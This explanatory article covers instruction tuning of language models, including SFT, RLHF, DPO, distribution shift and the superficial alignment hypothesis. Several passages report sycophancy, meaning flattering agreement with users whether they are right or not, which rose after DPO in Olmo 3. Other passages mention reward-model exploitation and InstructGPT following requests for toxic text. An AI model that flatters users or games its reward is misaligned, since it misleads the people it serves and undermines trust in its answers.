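# Instruction tuning of language models and its failures outside the training distribution

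## What is instruction tuning, and what counts as a shifted distribution?

Instruction tuning is the further training that turns a language model, a program that continues text, into an assistant that answers requests, such as ChatGPT or Claude. Developers train the model on many requests paired with good responses, and in later stages they reward it for responses that people or checking programs rate highly. The assistant usually does well on requests that resemble its training examples, but it is less predictable on requests that differ from them in wording, form, language, subject or setting. It may answer these just as well, or it may ignore part of the request, state something false, or behave in a way its developers tried to train out.

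### How a language model produces text

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters, and gives each one a number. There are typically between 50,000 and 200,000 possible tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers outside the field. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. In Barolo's example, after the words "The study found that", it might give "participants" 8%, "women" 6% and "men" 5%, with smaller shares for thousands of others. The software picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

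Pre-training sets these probabilities. Developers collect text from web pages, books and computer code and have the model predict each next token. They then adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is simply the next token in it. In the lecture slides *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, Lambert (2026) puts the usual amount of text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. The resulting model is called a base model.

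A prompt is the text that a user gives a model. A base model treats the prompt as the start of a document and continues it, so it may not answer an ordinary request. Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave an example in January 2022, which Kahn (2022) reported in *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"*. Given a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3, the company's 2020 base model, might well continue with "Please explain climate change to a six-year old" and then ask for an explanation of the big bang. This is a reasonable prediction, because the request could easily come from a list of similar ones, but it is no use as an answer. Lambert uses the same request to illustrate the kind of response developers want, which begins "People built a special rocket to go to the moon" and goes on to describe two astronauts who walked around and came home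 safely.

Lambert (2025) illustrates the contrast in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by giving two models the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida and fragments about internet gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. The tuned model Tülu 3 405B gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped. Both models gave the correct name but differed in what they added to it. The gap may be narrower now than the GPT-3 example suggests, since Lambert notes that base models are becoming more flexible as developers improve the mix of data used during and after pre-training.

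### The stages of post-training

Post-training is everything that developers do to a model after pre-training. Most of it falls under three methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses to requests, token by token.
- Preference training uses judgements of which of two responses is better. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) a second model learns to predict those judgements and its scores steer the training, while DPO (direct preference optimisation) adjusts the assistant straight from the pairs.
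- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) lets the model produce its own responses and has a program check them, for instance by comparing the final answer to a maths problem or running tests on code.

The moon landing example also illustrates preference training. Lambert's slides show the version for a child next to a drier one about the Apollo program and the collection of samples. Both answer the request, and a rater who picks the version for a child provides one preference judgement.

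The number of training stages has grown. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT from GPT-3 in three steps: SFT, training a model of the raters' preferences, and reinforcement learning against that model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published recipe, has eight stages. It starts with SFT, continues with reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding and following instructions, then trains the model as an agent that uses tools (in general, for coding and for search). The last stage is RLHF, which covers the qualities that no program can check.

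"Instruction tuning" has a narrow sense and a wide one. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, defines it narrowly as training on instructions paired with example answers, which is SFT. The wide sense also includes the preference training and reinforcement learning that follow. Lambert recalls that people used "RLHF" just as loosely soon after the release of ChatGPT, to mean all of post-training. This loose usage makes experiments harder to compare, because a weakness that researchers find after SFT alone may shrink or grow after the later stages, and the assistants that the public uses have been through several of those stages.

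### Training data, test data and the shift between them

A distribution here is a mix of prompts, defined by which kinds occur and how often. The training examples are drawn from the training distribution. The test distribution is the mix used to evaluate the model, or the mix that users send it. Distribution shift is any difference between the two, and prompts that are rare or absent in the training data are out-of-distribution (OOD).

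Researchers have always kept test examples apart from training examples because a model could memorise the training examples, as Hanada (2026) explains in *Deep Learning for Physicists*. For decades they did this by splitting one collection at random, which gives both parts the same distribution. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, reviewed 449 papers and found many studies in which models with excellent scores on random splits failed on texts of another genre, on longer sequences, or on the same problem in a slightly different form. InstructGPT's main test was stricter than a random split because its prompts came from customers who were absent from the training data. But these customers used the same service and presumably had similar needs, so the shift was small.

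An assistant also has more than one training distribution, because each training stage uses its own data. French and German are plentiful on the web, but the prompts Ouyang and colleagues used to tune InstructGPT were mostly English. For such a model, a French request is out-of-distribution (OOD) for tuning but not for pre-training, though InstructGPT did sometimes follow instructions in other languages. In discussions of instruction tuning, "OOD" usually means outside the post-training data, but the pre-training data matter more when the problem is a missing fact.

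The table below shows seven ways to shift one familiar request. Suppose the tuning data contain thousands of prompts like "Summarise this article in one paragraph", each with an English article attached, and almost none like those in the right-hand column.

| Kind of shift | Example prompt |
|---|---|
| New task | "Turn this article into a crossword with clues." |
| New wording | "whats the gist of this, just the main bits pls" |
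| New output constraint | "Summarise this article in exactly 40 words without using the word 'government'." |
| Request spread over several messages | "Shorten this article." Later: "It's for children." Later still: "Leave out the names." |
| New language | "Crynhowch yr erthygl hon mewn un paragraff." (the original request in Welsh) |
| Facts the model does not know | "Summarise what our town council decided last night." (no article attached) |
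| New role, such as an agent with tools | "Find every article on this subject in my files, summarise each one and email the summaries to the team." |

How different a prompt looks to a human reader is a poor guide to how much trouble it causes. Rewording a request seems trivial, yet Hanada warns that a small change in the prompt can change the output significantly. A new language is a bigger step, and *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, reports that performance can fall abruptly when the language changes or the jargon becomes highly specialised. The standard test for new tasks is to remove one type of task, such as translation, from the tuning data, tune the model on the rest, and then ask it for translations.

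Missing facts are the only shift that affects every model from the day it is released. Barolo gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025 with training data that stopped at 30 September 2024. The data lacked the ten months of events before the release, which only a search tool or the user's text could supply.

The last row shows how quickly the labels become outdated. InstructGPT's three steps included no agent training, whereas three of the eight stages in *Rufus-Air* are almost entirely agent training, and another uses reinforcement learning to train the model to follow instructions. A prompt that was far out of distribution for a 2022 model may be routine for a 2026 model. Results on older models should therefore be reported with their dates and training stages.

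### Why "out-of-distribution" is often an inference

Outsiders can rarely be confident that a prompt is out-of-distribution, because they rarely know what the training data contained. Barolo writes that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may disclose the date when data collection stopped or the number of tokens, but usually keep the detailed composition private. "Open-weight" models come with their parameters but often without their data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of developers' openness, lists training data among the topics companies are most opaque about. It also finds problems in how they report train-test overlap, which is the extent to which test questions also appear in the training data. A few projects, such as the OLMo 2 models from the research institute AI2, release everything.

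So outsiders mostly infer a shift from scores. They give the model one test that resembles widely available material and another that probably does not, and they attribute a lower score on the second to a shift. Hupkes and colleagues use the term "assumed shift" for studies that assume such a difference without checking it. They cite the BIG-bench collection of tests, where the researchers could not have checked because the models' training data were not public.

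The inference can fail in two ways. The unfamiliar test may just be harder, in which case the drop in score has little to do with training data. Or the training data may have included similar material, in which case a good score proves less than it seems to. Keeping the same problems and changing only their wording or language removes much of the first difficulty. Writing new questions after the model's release helps with the second, though a new question can still closely resemble an old one. Overlap with tuning data should be easier to check, since researchers who tune a model themselves can compare the tuning prompts with the test prompts directly. Hupkes and colleagues found in 2022 that few made this comparison.

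A cleaner alternative is to control the training data from the start. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a toy model trained only on TinyStories, a collection of stories written by GPT-4 that should contain no typing errors. The model reads single characters, so a misspelling cannot also change how a word is split into tokens. The experimenters then add typos to a chosen share of the words. The misspelled input is almost certainly out-of-distribution, and the experimenters can set the size of the shift. However, a toy model of short stories may behave very differently from a commercial assistant.

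### Three ways to fail

A bad response to a shifted prompt can mean that the model lacks the ability. Until recently, language models miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". Barolo traces the mistake to tokens, because the model received the word in chunks rather than as letters. The council meeting in the table is a similar case. If the model never received a record of the meeting, rewording the request will not produce a true summary.

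In other cases the model has the ability but does not use it as asked. For example, an assistant may write a 40-word summary when shown one but otherwise return 70 words. Ouyang and colleagues found that GPT-3 could answer questions about code, but it needed more careful prompting than InstructGPT and did not usually follow plain instructions in this area. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to the plain GPT-3 of equal size 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when the researchers added a few worked examples to GPT-3's prompt, so part of the gap came from how GPT-3 was prompted. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the tuning as a way to "unlock" capabilities GPT-3 already had.

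An assistant can also use an ability for the wrong purpose, and it may follow the request perfectly while doing so. OpenAI warned in the same announcement that models trained to follow instructions may become easier to misuse, because they also follow instructions to produce unsafe material. Flattery is another example. Preference training rewards agreeable answers, as Barolo notes, so a model may go along with a user's mistaken premise. Greater ability makes this kind of failure worse, whereas it would fix a simple lack of skill.

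Telling the cases apart takes more than one prompt. If a plainer wording or a worked example brings out the right response, the ability was present. If nothing helps, the ability is probably absent, though an untried prompt might still work. False statements are especially hard to sort because different causes can produce the same answer. An assistant that names the wrong winner of a local election may lack the information, may have it but fail to use it because the question was in Welsh, or may be repeating the user's own wrong guess.

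## How does instruction tuning turn a text predictor into an assistant?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the first stage, keeps the next-token prediction of pre-training but replaces the web pages with requests and responses.

### Collecting requests and responses

OpenAI had few suitable requests at first because people using plain GPT-3 rarely typed instructions, so Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to write the first prompts for InstructGPT. Some were arbitrary tasks, some included several worked examples, and some matched the uses that customers had described when they applied for access. OpenAI tuned an early model on this data, let customers try it, and took later prompts from them, with at most 200 from any one user. The final supervised fine-tuning (SFT) set had about 13,000 prompts, and the contractors wrote the responses.

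Handwritten responses are expensive, so developers also use cheaper sources of data. *StatLLaMA* (Zeng and Huang, 2026) lists research datasets rewritten as instructions, responses generated by a stronger model, and logs of real conversations. It warns that generated data can be repetitive and uniform in style.

### The chat template

A language model receives one stream of tokens, and plain text does not reliably show where one speaker stops and another starts. A chat template is a fixed pattern of markers that show where the user's message begins, where the assistant's response begins and where the response ends. Software applies the template to every training example and later to every message a user types, usually without showing it to the user.

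*Suan* (2026) describes a minimal version for Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 machine-generated pairs. An opening marker comes before each response, and the model must produce a matching marker when it has finished. A tuned model gives this closing marker a high probability after a complete answer, and the chat software stops generating when it appears. Llama 3.1 405B, the base model that ran on from George W. Bush to gambling law, had instead learned from documents in which the text mostly continues.

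Every tuning example contains the template, so the template is part of the training distribution. A prompt that lacks it, or uses another model's template, is out-of-distribution (OOD) regardless of what the user writes. Developers therefore store the template with the model. For example, the experiments in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) load it from the saved SFT model so that preference training uses the same template.

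### The supervised loss

The loss is a number that measures how badly the model predicts the example response. Write x for the prompt, y₁ to yₙ for the n tokens of the response, and p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) for the probability that the model gives to response token number t after reading the prompt and the earlier response tokens. With natural logarithms, the loss for one example is:

L = −(1/n) × [log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)]

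A token adds nothing to the loss if the model predicts it with certainty, and a lot if the model gives it a low probability. The prompt appears only as context, to the right of each bar. The loss doesn't include predictions of the prompt's own tokens, because an assistant's job is to answer questions rather than write them.

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of France?" and the response has three tokens: "Paris", a full stop and the end marker. Before tuning, the model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. The losses are 1.61, 0.69 and 2.30, with a mean of 1.54.

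Training then adjusts the model to reduce that number. The model computes a score for every candidate token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The loss falls fastest if the correct token's score rises in proportion to 1 − p, where p is its probability, while every other token's score falls in proportion to its own probability. To keep the arithmetic short, we can assume that each position has only one rival token and that a single step raises the correct token's score by exactly 1 − p and lowers the rival's by the same amount.

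| Response token | Probability before | Loss before | Change in score | Probability after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.20 | 1.61 | +0.8 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Full stop | 0.50 | 0.69 | +0.5 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| End marker | 0.10 | 2.30 | +0.9 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| Mean | | 1.54 | | | 0.61 |

The end marker gets the largest update because the model had assigned it the lowest probability. The probability of producing the whole response rises from 1% to 16%.

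Real training steps are much smaller, and they change the scores only indirectly, through the parameters. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a step that makes the end marker more likely after "Paris." also changes its probability after answers to other questions. Training on 13,000 prompts can affect the model's responses to other prompts only because the parameters are shared. The loss does not specify which of those other responses should change, or how.

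### Giving the prompt some weight

Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, tested whether ignoring the prompt tokens is a good choice. Their variant, Weighted Instruction Tuning, multiplies the prompt terms by a weight λₚ and the response terms by a weight λᵣ, both between 0 and 1:

L = −(1/N) × [λₚ × (sum of log p over prompt tokens) + λᵣ × (sum of log p over response tokens)]

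Here N counts the tokens whose weight is above zero, and each probability depends on all the tokens before it. Setting λₚ = 0 and λᵣ = 1 gives the ordinary loss, while setting both to 1 amounts to more pre-training. Even with a small weight, the prompt can contribute more to the loss than the response. If the question about France has ten tokens with an average loss of 2, then a prompt weight of 0.2 and a response weight of 0.8 give the prompt a weighted total of 4.0 and the response 3.7.

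The experimenters tuned five base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets of about 1,000, 52,000 and 150,000 examples. They tried 35 pairs of weights for each combination of model and dataset, which made 525 tuned models. In average score across five benchmarks, the ordinary loss was never the best of the 35 settings, and the best setting beat it by a mean of 6.55%. Both results are weaker than they sound, because any single setting out of 35 would rarely come first by luck, and the experimenters chose the winners by the same benchmark scores that they reported. Six of the 15 combinations gained over 10%, and the other nine gained under 5%.

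Their evidence on reworded prompts is more convincing. They tested models on variants of 5,000 Alpaca prompts, using a sensitivity index that measures how much a model's behaviour changes when a prompt keeps its meaning but gains spelling errors, new wording or a new format. The ordinary loss gave the least sensitive model in only one of the 15 combinations, and the tuned model was often more sensitive than its base model. Llama-3-8B became more sensitive with all three datasets.

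Lowering the response weight consistently reduced sensitivity, and this trend does not depend on selecting the best setting. However, a model that ignored its prompt would also count as insensitive, so a low score is only useful alongside good answers. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore recommend a moderate response weight. They suspect that full weight encourages the model to memorise patterns in the responses. Ordinary tuning also made the training prompts less probable, which they think may harm comprehension, though they did not test this directly.

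Part of the benefit remained after preference training. DPO (direct preference optimisation) gave results 2.44% better when applied to the models trained with the best SFT loss weights than when applied after the ordinary loss. No single pair of weights was best for all models and datasets, and the experiment did not include large models.

### Learning from comparisons

SFT shows the model one good response per prompt, but it doesn't directly show which of two plausible responses is better, so InstructGPT's developers also collected rankings. For each prompt, a labeller ranked four to nine responses, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

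These pairs train a reward model, which Ouyang and colleagues made from an SFT model by replacing its last layer so that it outputs a single score. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x, y⁺ for the preferred response in a pair and y⁻ for the other. The loss for the pair is:

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference in scores into a predicted probability that the labeller prefers y⁺. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13.

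In the reinforcement learning step, the model writes its own response to a customer's prompt and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) then adjusts the model to raise this quantity:

r(x, y) − β × log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability of the response under the model in training, π₀(y | x) is its probability under the SFT model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from the SFT model. Without this penalty, the model could learn to produce odd responses that the reward model scores too highly. Training for the final version of InstructGPT also included some ordinary pre-training, to limit drops in performance on tasks such as translation.

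DPO removes the separate reward model. It uses the pairwise loss above but replaces each score r(x, y) with β × log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], so the scores come from the assistant's own probabilities. *WildTrace* (2026) notes that developers typically apply DPO after SFT.

### What the early tests held out

Four projects from 2021 and 2022 set the pattern for testing instruction tuning. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) introduced FLAN, which was built at Google. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Webson, Raffel and colleagues, 2021) introduced T0. *SUPER-NATURALINSTRUCTIONS* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) collected 1,616 tasks and used some of them to train a model called Tk-Instruct. These three projects used only SFT, while the fourth, InstructGPT, also used RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback).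 All four reported that tuning generalised, but they kept different things out of training.

| Model | Tuning data | Kept out of training | Still shared with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN (137 billion parameters) | 62 datasets in 12 groups, minus the test group, with ten instruction templates per dataset | One group of tasks at a time, with a separately tuned model for each test | Short instructions by the same writers |
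| T0 (11 billion) | 39 datasets with about eight prompts each | Four types of task at once, plus 14 tasks from the BIG-bench collection | The pool of prompt writers, except for BIG-bench |
| Tk-Instruct (11 billion) | 757 English tasks | 12 categories, with 119 English tasks | The layout: a full definition and two worked examples |
| InstructGPT (up to 175 billion) | About 13,000 prompts with written responses and 33,000 with rankings | Customers and, in one check, labellers | The service and the usual kinds of request |

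Before testing whether FLAN could judge if one sentence follows from another, Wei and colleagues also removed the paraphrasing datasets from the tuning data, because the two skills overlap. FLAN still beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had worked examples in its prompt. When the researchers tuned the model on the same inputs and outputs without instructions, or with only the dataset's name, it did substantially worse on new tasks. Instruction tuning helped little when the task was already to finish a sentence, improving results on only three of seven such datasets.

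Instruction tuning improved performance on new tasks for models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but reduced it for models with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning the training tasks used up the smaller models' capacity.

Webson and colleagues soon showed with T0 that 8 billion parameters was not a general threshold, as they saw gains in models of 3 and 11 billion. The larger model matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets at about a sixteenth of its size. They suggested two reasons why their results differed from FLAN's. T0's base model had first learned to fill gaps in text, which may be better preparation than next-token prediction alone, and T0's prompts were longer and more varied. They did not separate the effects of the two, but their experiments do support using varied prompts. Going from one prompt per dataset to an average of 5.7 raised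 the median score on 8 of the 11 datasets and narrowed the spread between wordings on 7.

Instructions could also hurt performance. On HellaSwag, where the model chooses the right ending for a passage, T0's median score rose from 33.65% to 57.93% when the researchers removed the instructions from the prompt.

T0 did much worse on tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions. Wang and colleagues scored responses by their word overlap with a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. T0 scored 32.3 and its untuned base model 30.2, while copying the answer from a worked example in the prompt scored 28.5. The researchers suspect that T0 did poorly because of the style of the instructions, and the prompts did differ from those it was trained on. Task definitions in Super-NaturalInstructions averaged 57 words, against 25 in the collection that supplied T0's prompts. The test prompts also included two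 worked examples, while T0's training prompts had none. Wang and colleagues also made T0 write its answer, whereas Webson and colleagues had let it pick the most probable of several listed answers.

A more controlled experiment by Wang and colleagues supports their suspicion. They tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on definitions alone. It scored 45.0 on new tasks that came with definitions, but 31.1 when the same tasks came with a single worked example instead. Another copy, tuned only on pairs of worked examples, fell from 49.3 to 22.4 when it received only a definition. Copies tuned on both definitions and examples did well with either. The tasks and the base model stayed the same, so the change in instruction format caused the drop.

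In two comparisons of instruction-tuned models, the winner was the model whose training data looked more like the test. Tk-Instruct scored 62.0 on the new English tasks, while InstructGPT, which has 16 times as many parameters, scored 52.1. But Tk-Instruct had been trained on hundreds of tasks in exactly the same layout. Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on customers' prompts against two versions of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, one tuned on FLAN's data and the other on T0's. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%.

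Labellers preferred the responses of the 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. To check that the model had not merely learned the tastes of its own labellers, OpenAI hired others who had produced no training data. These new labellers preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, though they came from the same suppliers as the original ones. Reward models predicted the choices of labellers in their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers only slightly less often, at 69.6%.

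On tasks where the response should contain only information from the supplied text, such as summaries, InstructGPT added unsupported material 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. These figures do not cover questions that the model must answer from memory. InstructGPT also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, and about the same number without that request. When the prompt asked for toxic language, its outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's. These results fit a model that has become better at following instructions, whether good or bad. Two tests of social bias showed no significant improvement.

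Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged several limits of this work. Their roughly 40 contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. They agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, and usually only one of them judged each comparison. The model still performed badly on instructions with several constraints, and it hedged on easy questions. It also answered questions as if their false premises were true. When a user asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. The researchers blamed such answers on a shortage of false premises in the training prompts. They suspected that the hedging came partly from their telling the contractors to reward humility. They believed they could greatly reduce both faults by having people seek out prompts that provoke them and adding those prompts, with better responses, to the training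 data.

### How current open recipes build their data

Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, established the sequence of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The version for the OLMo 2 models has about 939,000 SFT prompts, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), about 70 times as many as InstructGPT had. For the RLVR stage, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists maths problems and prompts with constraints.

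Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, keep the three stages but produce two kinds of assistant. Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. The SFT set for Instruct has 2,152,112 examples. A breakdown in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes:

- 302,406 examples from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot
- 227,579 examples of using tools
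- 186,345 Python programming problems
- 136,833 examples of following precise instructions

Tool use and exact output constraints are therefore a large part of this model's training distribution.

Small choices in preparing the data can change that distribution. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* dropped every Olmo 3 conversation with a missing or invalid message, about 208,000 in all. A message that only calls a tool often contains no text, so the filter may have removed much of the tool-use data.

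People no longer rank most of the responses. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how the developers of Olmo 3 Instruct built its preference set of 259,922 pairs. For 125,000 pairs, they took the preferred response from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, on the assumption that the larger model writes better. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs. The developers also added pairs from longer conversations and adjusted the lengths of responses to discourage rambling.

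This method is cheap, but models can learn behavior from it that its designers didn't intend. The same study measured sycophantic agreement, which means agreeing with a user whether or not the user is right. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high after RLVR. Training only on the pairs from the large and small models produced more sycophantic agreement than training only on the GPT-judged pairs.

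Post-training also makes up a larger share of training than it once did. InstructGPT's SFT and reinforcement learning together took less than 2% as much compute as pre-training GPT-3. For Olmo 3 Think 32B, post-training took about nine of the 56 days, although that includes repeated runs to find good settings.

The boundary between base training and tuning is also less clear. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and written-out reasoning into a later part of base training to prepare the model for the training that followed. Olmo 3 Base had therefore been trained on requests with responses before SFT began, so comparing it with the finished assistant leaves out part of what the instruction data contributed.

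## Does instruction tuning teach new abilities or bring out existing ones?

Olmo 3 already had some of what makes it an assistant before SFT began. Researchers disagree about how far this is true of instruction tuning in general. Some think pre-training supplies nearly all of a model's abilities and tuning only selects which ones appear in its responses. Others think tuning also adds abilities. The difference matters for unfamiliar prompts, because an ability from pre-training may work far outside the tuning data, provided the model uses it, while an ability learned in tuning may not extend much beyond prompts like the tuning examples.

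### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known statement of the view that instruction tuning brings out existing abilities is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named in *LIMA*. It holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pre-training, and that alignment, their word for post-training, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Web text includes helpful answers alongside jokes, adverts and lists of unanswered questions, and on this view tuning makes the model write like the helpful answers. If that is all tuning does, a small set of examples should be enough.

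To test this, Zhou and colleagues tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 examples, using SFT and no preference training. They took 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions. The prompts were varied, but the responses all had the tone of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers compared the tuned model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 new prompts and rated its response as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than the same base model tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

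Experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model suggested that the number of examples mattered less than their quality and variety. ChatGPT's grades for the model's responses stayed roughly the same when the model was trained on up to 16 times as many examples from Stack Exchange. Removing the quality filters lowered the grades by half a point on a six-point scale, and replacing the varied Stack Exchange questions with "how to" titles from wikiHow also lowered them.

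The 43% figure includes ties, so GPT-4 still won most comparisons. Most of the test prompts were open-ended, such as requests for advice, where tone and layout matter a lot, so the test could not show whether 1,000 examples are enough for tasks with a right answer.

### Instruction following without instruction tuning

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, went further and removed parts of the tuning that seem essential. They used two base models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B-Feb2024. OLMo is weaker, but its developers did not deliberately include instruction data in its pre-training.

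The first method, response tuning, keeps LIMA's responses and the chat template but leaves the instruction blank, so the model is trained on good responses without the requests they answer. The second method is ordinary SFT on a single narrow task, such as writing a poem from its title. The third uses no training and instead adjusts the base model's probabilities with three hand-written rules.

Each model was compared with a version of its base model tuned on LIMA's full pairs. A language model judged which of the two responded better to each test instruction, with a correction for length, so a win rate of 50% would mean equal quality.

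| What the base model received | Win rate, Llama-2-7B | Win rate, OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| 1,030 responses without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| 1,000 maths word problems with solutions | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| 571 poems with titles | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| 374 requests for short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 recipes with names of dishes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| 1,000 chess games with players' ratings | 2.1% | 6.3% |
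| Three hand-written rules | 24.4% | Not tested |

Response tuning came close to full instruction tuning. Some responses restate the request, which could let the model work out the missing instruction, but this seems to explain little of the result. Fewer than 10% of LIMA's responses begin with a restatement, and removing the restatements left OLMo's win rate almost unchanged, at 43.3%.

An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, independently found much the same with four newer base models and three datasets. Averaged over the datasets, people judged 90% of the responses from a response-tuned Gemma-2-9B acceptable and rejected 94% of those from the untuned model. When people compared response tuning directly with full instruction tuning for Llama-3.1-8B, they called 72% to 82% of the pairs a tie, depending on the dataset, although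 a GPT-4 judge gave response tuning a win rate of only about 40%. The gap between the two methods may therefore be smaller than the win rates suggest. Where full instruction tuning did better, its responses were often better formatted for the request.

The base models could already match responses to requests. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by giving a model an instruction with two good responses, one written for that instruction and one written for another. The untuned Llama-2-7B gave the correct response a higher probability in 80.4% of cases, and the instruction-tuned version did so in 77.4%. They suggest that base models still don't answer because they give both responses a lower probability than other kinds of text, such as a further question. Since the right response already ranks above the wrong one, raising the probability of all good responses together can be enough to make the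 model produce it.

### Why narrow training did not confine the model

That explanation doesn't obviously cover the models trained on a single task. The poetry-tuned models wrote ordinary prose when the request called for it, even though they had been tuned only on poems. Hewitt and colleagues suspected that a very simple change to a base model's probabilities is enough to produce instruction following, so many kinds of training make that change by accident. They wrote the three rules to test this.

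The rules add to the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. Adding s to a token's score multiplies its probability by eˢ, before rescaling makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the earlier example about the capital of France, adding 3 to the end marker's score would raise its probability from 0.1 to 0.69.

- The first rule raises the score of the end marker steadily as the response gets longer.
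- The second changes the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. It lowers "I" and "We", for example, because the base model often began mistaken refusals with such words.
- The third lowers the score of every token that the response already contains.

None of these rules depends on the user's request, so everything relevant in the response must come from the base model. Removing any one rule reduced the win rate from 24.4% to between 10.4% and 16.3%. The experiment shows that a simple change to the base model can be enough to make it follow instructions, but not that narrow tuning makes the same change. The experimenters also adjusted the rules by hand on separate test questions, and 24.4% is well below the 50% that would mean equal performance.

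The maths-tuned model gives a better idea of what narrow training does. When a request closely resembled its training problems, it answered in their style and notation. On most other requests it wrote ordinary text but ended with four hash signs and a number, as in the training solutions. Only the chess-tuned model answered almost everything in its training format, a list of moves. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this is partly because chess games begin in so few ways, which makes the opening tokens easy to learn regardless of the prompt.

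They conclude that developers need to give a model tuned for one purpose the same safety testing as a general chatbot, because it may still act like one when a request falls outside that purpose.

### The case that tuning adds something

The strongest criticism of the hypothesis comes from tasks with answers that a program can check. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, applied SFT to base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families, with up to 10,000 examples for each task. The tasks were school maths, programming, questions that need several steps, and following precise instructions. Performance P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

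P ∝ D^(1/b)

Each doubling of the data therefore multiplies the score by the same factor. If b were 4, the factor would be about 1.19, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 examples would raise a score of 40% to about 48%. The law can hold only over a limited range, because no score can exceed 100%, but LIMA's plateau did not appear in these tests. The fit was less regular for following instructions than for maths and programming.

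Raghavendra and colleagues also used GPT-4o to classify the mistakes of Llama-3 models. Formatting errors had mostly stopped falling by 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew.

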